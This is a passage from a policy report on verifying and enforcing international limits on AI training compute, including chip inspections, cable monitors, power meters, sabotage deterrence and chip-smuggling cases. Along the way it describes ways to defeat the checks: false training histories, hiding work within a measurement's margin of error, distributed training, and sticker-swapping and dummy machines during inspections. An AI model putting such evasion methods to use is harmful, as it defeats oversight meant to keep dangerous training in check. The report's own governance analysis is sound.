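6. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training, check that the results nearly match, and work out how many operations the whole run took.

The procedure works because the numbers inside a model depend on everything that happened during its training. A developer who invented a shorter or more innocent training history would have to make it produce the same millions of numbers. Inspectors repeat only short stretches of the training, so they need far less computing than the original run did.

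Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, since one incriminating hash is enough. Shavit considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and runs of about 10²⁵ operations. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching such a run within a month of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, the job would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

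The number of inspectors the agency would need depends heavily on the limit. With today's 20 million chips and Shavit's other assumptions, it would need almost 5,000 to catch training runs of 10²⁴ operations, nearly 500 for runs of 10²⁵, and only about 50 for runs of 10²⁶. Larger runs require fewer inspectors because they use more of the world's chips, so a random sample is more likely to include one of those chips.

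Nobody has put this procedure into practice, and its central test, in step 6, is not yet secure. Shavit left that problem for others to solve. Researchers have found ways to fool earlier versions of the test with false histories. Small variations in the hardware also mean that repeating a training run never gives exactly the same result, so inspectors must accept some difference, which a cheat could exploit. Shavit also noted that the same chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and that owners would have to be allowed some unmonitored chips until somebody finds a reliable way to tell such work from AI training.

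Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a newer design that would monitor cables instead of chips. A device on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world would calculate hashes of all data entering or leaving and send them to inspectors. The inspectors would later choose some hashes at random, and the data centre's owner would have to supply the original data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and compare the results. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

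Optical splitters in the device would divide a beam of light so that the owner could see exactly what the inspectors received. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other, which could contain a hidden function that no practical test would reveal.

The device is meant to make it infeasible to send the results of a forbidden training run out of the data centre by cable, though it would not stop the run itself. Guards would have to stop people from leaving with the results, since a model with 70 billion parameters fits on a memory stick. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

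Power meters offer a cruder check. Inspectors would use the chips' electricity consumption to estimate how much work they had done, then compare the estimate with what the owner declared. An owner could hide undeclared work within the estimate's margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5 per cent corresponds to 5,000 chips, which could perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is more than the European Union's threshold, though well below a limit of 10²⁶.

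### Six layers and how ready they are

No single check is reliable enough, so Baker and his colleagues propose six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to reveal a violation even if the others fail. The table lists the six layers, followed by three methods that support them.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | State of development |
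|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which model and code a chip ran | Basic versions exist, but versions that could withstand a hostile state need development |
| Devices on network cables | What data moved between chips or left the site | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | Simple sensors exist, but the methods of analysis need development |
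| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Exist for other rules and could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Exist in other fields and could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Exists |
| Chip directory | Who owns which chips | Could start now for new chips, but many older ones need tracing |
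| Visits to data centres | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Could start now |
| Neutral data centre for sensitive checks | Whether secret data obey the rules | Only an idea |

The layers that rely on people are the most ready because large AI projects employ so many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Anyone on such a project might notice that it was much larger than declared. But a government could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

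The features inside chips would reveal the most, but they are hard to secure. Baker and his colleagues point out that researchers on low budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. In 2024, Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own version of the relevant technology and that of its competitor AMD. Owners can correct some faults with new software, but others are built into the chip, which would have to be replaced. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

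Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect faster progress with separate devices than with new features inside chips. Engineers might build and install the devices after as little as several months of concentrated work. New chip features would take several years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and data centres would then have to buy the new chips. The researchers judge that nobody could reliably verify rules on computing in data centres today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. For weapons that use AI, they expect verification to be only "limited" even then, partly because secrecy makes drones hard to inspect.

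The forecast depends on work that had hardly begun when Baker and his colleagues wrote. They found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on tamper-proof devices to monitor AI chips, with another $2–10 million expected for related work in 2025. That is enough to pay for prototypes, but not to equip every large data centre or hire the skilled attackers who should test the equipment first. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 were in effect asking the US government to pay for this kind of work.

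*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection visits to data centres as usable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of audit, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. A government could therefore start inspections quickly, but for some years they would be better at catching careless violations than those a state was determined to hide.

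The six layers are also not fully independent, because cable devices and power meters can only monitor data centres that inspectors know about. If a country hides enough chips, the checks at its declared sites can all work perfectly and still miss training done on the hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight sets of proposals and found that they focused mostly on monitoring declared chips and less on finding hidden ones.

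### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

To check a training run, inspectors need information about the developer's finished model, training data and methods, which are its most valuable secrets. To protect these secrets, Shavit proposed using a small group of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. Harack and colleagues develop this idea into a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together.

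The developer would first hand over only hashes. If inspectors wanted to examine a particular run, the developer would bring its data to the neutral data centre, where a program would check that the data matched the earlier hashes and that the run obeyed the rules. Only a short answer, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. Each government could inspect the program in advance, and the developer's own guards could make sure nobody took the data away.

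The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, has tested a related method on a small scale. It worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, on safety tests that kept each side's information secret. They used "confidential computing", a feature of some existing chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing each other's data. The partners wanted the test to succeed, but under an agreement between the United States and China, the method would have to withstand hackers from both governments.

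Military data centres are harder to open to inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that an inspector checking the chips doesn't also see a new weapon. They also want researchers to study whether inspectors could check data centres built in containers before an army moves them to a secret place. Under Shavit's plan, an owner could also remove the storage from a server and send the server to a neutral site for inspection.

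These methods partly answer Trump's objection that a country in the lead doesn't open its work to others. A rival would learn whether an American company had obeyed the limit without seeing the company's model. The rival would still learn where the large data centres are and how many chips they hold. Baker and his colleagues think governments could accept that, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. Harack (2026) likewise argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal secrets. He may be right about the tools, but nobody has yet built a neutral data centre that two rivals trust.

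### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that rate holds, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The table shows how many chips such a run would need over 100 days, on the earlier assumptions.

| Training run | H100s | Power | Chips three times as fast | Power |
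|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations today | 29,000 | 40 MW | 9,600 | 27 MW |
| Same result after one year | 9,600 | 14 MW | 3,200 | 9 MW |
| Same result after two years | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,100 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations today | 290 | 0.4 MW | 96 | 0.3 MW |

The site would fall below 10 megawatts after about 15 months with H100s, or in less than a year with the faster chips. Clymer's program stopped finding data centres at 10 megawatts.

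A company that obeys the limit benefits too. After two years, a legal run just below 10²⁶ operations could achieve what would take 9 × 10²⁶ today. If governments chose the limit because models above it seemed dangerous, they would have to lower it to a ninth of its original level to keep the same protection. They would then have to find smaller sites and examine more chips, so the agreement would become more expensive to enforce each year even if nobody cheated.

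Advocates of limits disagree about where to start. Of the four proposals with a numerical ban that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's sets the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ operations. Another sets it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. On the assumptions in the example, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs 290,000 H100s and about 400 megawatts, and governments would have several years before better methods could produce the same result in a run too small for satellites to find. But a limit that high also allows much stronger models. Runs just above MIRI's limit are already too small for satellites to find, so enforcing it would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.

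Baker and his colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular AI ability indefinitely. They think verification should cover the newest and most capable models, so that governments can understand the risks and prepare defences before others can build equally capable models cheaply. A government could gain more time by limiting chip production or research on better methods, at considerable cost. On this view, an agreement can delay a dangerous ability by some years, and its value depends on how people use that time.

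### Computing that the limit misses

Developers can spread a training run over many sites, each of which looks ordinary from outside. This used to slow training a lot because chips in distant places exchange data slowly, but developers are getting better at it. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic case, that a run spread over many sites will soon be almost as efficient as a run at one site. If so, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and satellites would be little help. The chip directory would still work, because the run needs the same total number of chips wherever they are. Whistleblowers might still help too, since more sites usually mean more staff.

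Smuggling makes the chip directory less reliable. Countries that cannot legally buy the best chips have a reason to get them through intermediaries. A missing shipment matters more as the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run falls. Random checks of serial numbers can show that an owner no longer has a chip, but not where it went. Investigators would have to trace it through customs records, payments and intelligence.

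A limit on training compute does not count the computing a finished model uses, so a developer can improve results without more training by letting the model work on problems for longer. Training and use also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeeded. Most of the computing may go into these attempts, and a badly written rule might not count them.

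Governments could instead limit all large uses of computing, but inspectors would then have to monitor services that millions of people use. Power measurements can sometimes distinguish training from ordinary use, though Baker and his colleagues consider them too coarse to show whether a particular activity was allowed. Shavit thought ordinary use might be fairly simple to check in one respect, because the model in a chip's memory doesn't change while people use it. Inspectors could therefore compare a copy with the model the owner had declared.

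Almost none of these checks cover published models. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, many people can run copies on ordinary graphics cards. They can also train the model further for a small fraction of the original cost, so a new model may be much more capable than its own training compute suggests. The MIRI draft covers this case with its lower limit of 10²³ operations for retraining existing models, but a run of that size needs only 29 H100s for 100 days. Shavit, like Scher and colleagues, objects to monitoring people's own computers to catch still smaller runs. He would rather have inspectors stop a dangerous model before anyone finishes training it, because they cannot recall copies afterwards.

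## Enforcement when a state or armed group breaks the rules

Inspectors can report that a state has broken a treaty, but only other governments can punish the state, and they have often been slow or unwilling to act. A leader who considers cheating will weigh the possible gain against the chance of getting caught and the likely punishment.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats unseen and loses L if others catch it, and the chance that they catch it is d. On average, cheating is then worth

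(1 − d) × G − d × L

A state that obeys neither gains nor loses anything. Compliance therefore pays when the average is below zero, which happens when

d > G ÷ (G + L)

With G = 3, the chance of detection must exceed 0.75 if L = 1, but only 0.25 if L = 9. Heavy punishment can therefore make up for weak inspections if the state expects to be punished. If it sees only a one-in-three chance that other governments will act, the expected punishment falls from 9 to 3, and the chance of detection must exceed 0.5.

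The formula leaves out the fear that others are cheating. Suppose a state would lose 6 if it obeyed while its rival cheated, could avoid that loss by cheating too, and thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as not. It then loses 3 on average by obeying. Even with L = 9, the chance of detection must now exceed 0.5 instead of 0.25 to deter cheating. Good inspections make cheating riskier and also make each side less suspicious of the other.

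The formula also assumes that a state loses its gain when others catch it. But a state that finishes a bomb before anyone responds still has the bomb. If it keeps the gain of 3 even when caught, a punishment of 9 deters it only if the chance of detection is above one in three, and a punishment of 1 never does. The problem could be worse with superintelligence, because a state that controlled one might be able to prevent the punishment.

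### Six ways to respond

Governments have six main ways to respond to a breach, listed here from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Response | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Nobody except the accuser | The accused can deny everything |
| Suspension of treaty rights | The treaty's members, usually by vote | The rights may be worth little to a cheat |
| Sanctions on trade and finance | Each country that applies them | Other countries may keep trading |
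| Export controls on key technology | The countries that make it | Smuggling and home-made substitutes |
| Security Council measures | Nine of the council's fifteen members, with no veto | Permanent members protect themselves and their friends |
| Armed force | Any state able and willing to use it | It may start a war |

The Security Council can order every country to apply sanctions, and it can authorise force. The UN Charter allows force without the Council's approval only in self-defence. The permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto Council measures against themselves, which protects them from the strongest lawful punishments.

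### Four cases

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, when the Soviet Union was already expanding its secret programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly accused Moscow the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. No government took a complaint to the Security Council. After a defector exposed the programme in 1989, Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, while they wanted his help in ending the Cold War. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation and ordered the work to stop in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Over those seventeen years, the Soviet government faced almost no consequences abroad for the programme.

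The convention may still have done some good. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, points out that scientists could no longer admit to working on biological weapons and that hardly any state claims to have them. He thinks the convention probably greatly reduced these weapons' effect on world affairs, though he grants that nobody can know what states would have built without it.

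Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Security Council had warned that it would impose measures if Syria used such weapons again, but Syrian forces were dropping chlorine by 2014. In April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed sanctions and, later that year, an extension of the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights only in April 2021.

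Force came faster, with the United States firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later the Syrian government used chlorine in Douma, killing 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. Large chemical attacks then stopped, but by then the government was winning the war and had less use for gas. The threat of force in 2013 achieved more than these strikes did, since it got Syria to give up most of its stockpile. Fear of reprisal, which CNAS considers the main restraint in wartime, had little effect because the rebels had no comparable weapons.

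North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium accounts, it announced that it would leave. It suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but the council imposed no broad sanctions until October 2006, days after the first North Korean nuclear test.

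Later sanctions covered most of North Korea's exports but did not prevent five more tests. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. This is the clearest case of breakout, because others detected the breach but North Korea kept what it had gained. The 1994 deal had held back plutonium production for eight years, longer than any punishment did.

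Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had not found it in breach. Israel acted on its own suspicion that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no sanctions.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is disputed. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the attack and afterwards started a much larger, secret one based on enriched uranium. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had both a reactor and a bomb by 1991. Either way, the bombing removed a plant that inspectors could visit, and Iraq hid its later work from them.

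### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

Some people would attack a forbidden data centre, much as Israel attacked the Osirak reactor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries in an AI moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that could begin without a treaty (Hendrycks et al., 2025).

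The paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger them all. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project to build one before it was finished. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. If each government expects this, none should dare to race. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

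Nuclear deterrence, however, works by retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to human-level AI, expresses the difference in a formula. A nuclear first strike is worth launching only if the value of success exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of making the attempt, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage if that fails. Take I = 1 and D = 100. If π is 0.9, success must be worth more than about 12. If π is 0.1, it must be worth more than 910, so a state that can hide its missiles well is fairly safe. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race has no such second strike, because the winner would dominate it completely. Punishment after the event would come too late, and only sabotage beforehand would work.

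Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads could deter the winner.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. L in the compliance formula is then zero, so any chance of detection below certainty is too low. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a racing state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. But those measures would have to harm the state beyond its AI programme,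 and MIRI warns that such threats are much more likely to lead to war.

The damage that sabotage can do is also uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. MIRI replies that developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which continued at a slower pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could strike hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons.

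Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing it at fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that developers approach this point gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and that a rival might have very little time to act once they reached it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, and they argue that a vague line can still deter. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a foreign government might not know how far a company had automated its research.

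That government would have to rely on spies. This is the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan. They also argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this second argument circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

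Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other for a reason to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became resistant to hackers, only missiles would be left as a threat. Supporters of mutual sabotage therefore have a reason to want weak defences. Delaney lists policies that would suit them, including building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity. But weak defences would also make the models easier to steal.

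RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains by launching one. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so that no moment would give one country absolute dominance. If he is wrong, resilience would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one.

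Delaney estimates the chance that China would actually slow the United States in this way. He puts 70 per cent on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60 per cent on it then delaying American AI by at least six months, and 60 per cent on the United States backing down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are his personal judgements. He treats them as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight. Even so, a one-in-four chance is high enough to worry about, though too low for anyone to rely on.

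The threat would make more sense as a way to enforce an agreed limit than to replace one. A treaty capping the size of training runs would give both sides a clearer line. MIRI recommends drawing that line early, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, where others can see a breach in time to respond.

### How well chip controls have held

The record of chip smuggling into China shows how well exporters could deny advanced AI chips to a country that broke a treaty. The smuggling itself does not break one, because China never agreed to the American restrictions on these chips.

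Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on 1 October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him of selling servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China while telling manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a licence. He has not been convicted. One order was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so this order alone would have supplied 216 of the 290 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days.

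In a larger case, Wally Liaw, co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and others allegedly sent China about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a Bangkok company had nominally bought. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors say that inspectors saw dummy machines after the real ones had left, and that a video shows people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before a government inspection. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker whom prosecutors place in the video, pleaded guilty to four counts in November.

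Some American officials believe that smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted chips into China, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia rejects the criticism of its checks and says Chinese buyers have less need to smuggle now that Huawei's chips have improved. If the officials are right, the smuggled chips make up only about 0.6 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips. Smuggling on that scale is a small problem for a trade restriction meant to keep a rival behind, but it would be a serious one for a ban on dangerous training runs, because 115,000 chips as fast as the H100 could do about four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

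The American government has also approved the shipment of far more advanced chips to Chinese companies than smugglers are thought to have taken. It approved nearly 900,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD wanted the sales. An exporter that enforced a treaty by withholding chips would face the same pressure from its own companies.

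New rules took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The licence requirement closes the route Lui allegedly used. The rules also cover Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres together and can apply to chips already installed.

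The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 100 days, that many chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the MIRI draft's ban threshold but far below 10²⁶. A Chinese company could try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected suppliers, and each supplier would have to find out who really owned its customer.

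Using the controls now also weakens them as a punishment. The United States can't threaten to cut China off from chips it already refuses to sell. It could offer to relax the controls if China joined an agreement and restore them after a breach, but the threat of restoring them loses force as China learns to make its own chips.

### Armed groups and unattributed attacks

Most punishments for breaking a treaty on autonomous weapons would have little effect on an armed group. It has no voting rights to suspend and little lawful trade to cut off, and its members may already expect their enemies to kill them. The law of war binds organised armed groups in a civil war even though they cannot join treaties. Dozens have also signed a pledge against anti-personnel mines that the Swiss organisation Geneva Call runs, so some groups care about their reputation. Groups that want to be recognised as a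 government have the most reason to care.

In 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters in Mosul dropped grenades from human-piloted commercial drones. The Chinese manufacturer DJI responded by changing its software so that its drones would not fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, but users could alter the software or buy another make. Trager wants similar safeguards to stop people from turning commercial AI into weapons, and compares them to the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear warhead. Armies want those locks to work, whereas someone building a weapon at home wants to remove the safeguards, and can share the altered software after succeeding once.

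Parts are hard to control for the same reason. Resellers can supply Russia with minicomputers for its drones, and an armed group would need far fewer. Trager doubts governments can keep simple autonomous drones from spreading, but he and Kallenborn both think large swarms may need the resources of a state. Trager would let a few states have the technology and make them responsible for keeping it from everyone else. Those states would have a strong interest in doing so, but other countries would probably resent the arrangement, as India resents the nuclear treaty.

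Punishing a violation also requires knowing who committed it. On 14 September 2019, drones and missiles hit two Saudi oil plants and briefly halved the country's oil production. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, claimed the attack. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it, and UN investigators doubted that the Houthis had launched the weapons. The wreckage suggested that the weapons were made in Iran but did not show who had ordered the attack. The United States responded by imposing sanctions and sending more troops to Saudi Arabia, but did not attack Iran.

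Everyone can see that a drone attack has happened, so the unknown in the compliance formula becomes the chance of proving who was responsible. To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, investigators must also prove that software chose the target. If each proof has an independent 50% chance of success, they will prove both a quarter of the time. The punishment must then exceed 9 to deter an attacker who would gain 3. Proving that software chose the target matters less when the victims are civilians, because deliberately killing civilians is a crime whether a person or software chose them.

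Trager worries that autonomous weapons could let someone kill political leaders or human rights campaigners without being identified, and that the victims' side might take revenge on whoever it suspected. Governments could reduce that danger by requiring exporters to record the buyer of every armed drone. Investigators who found a serial number in the wreckage could then at least trace the weapon to its first owner, usually a state with trade and a reputation to lose. A drone built from hobby parts would have no such record.
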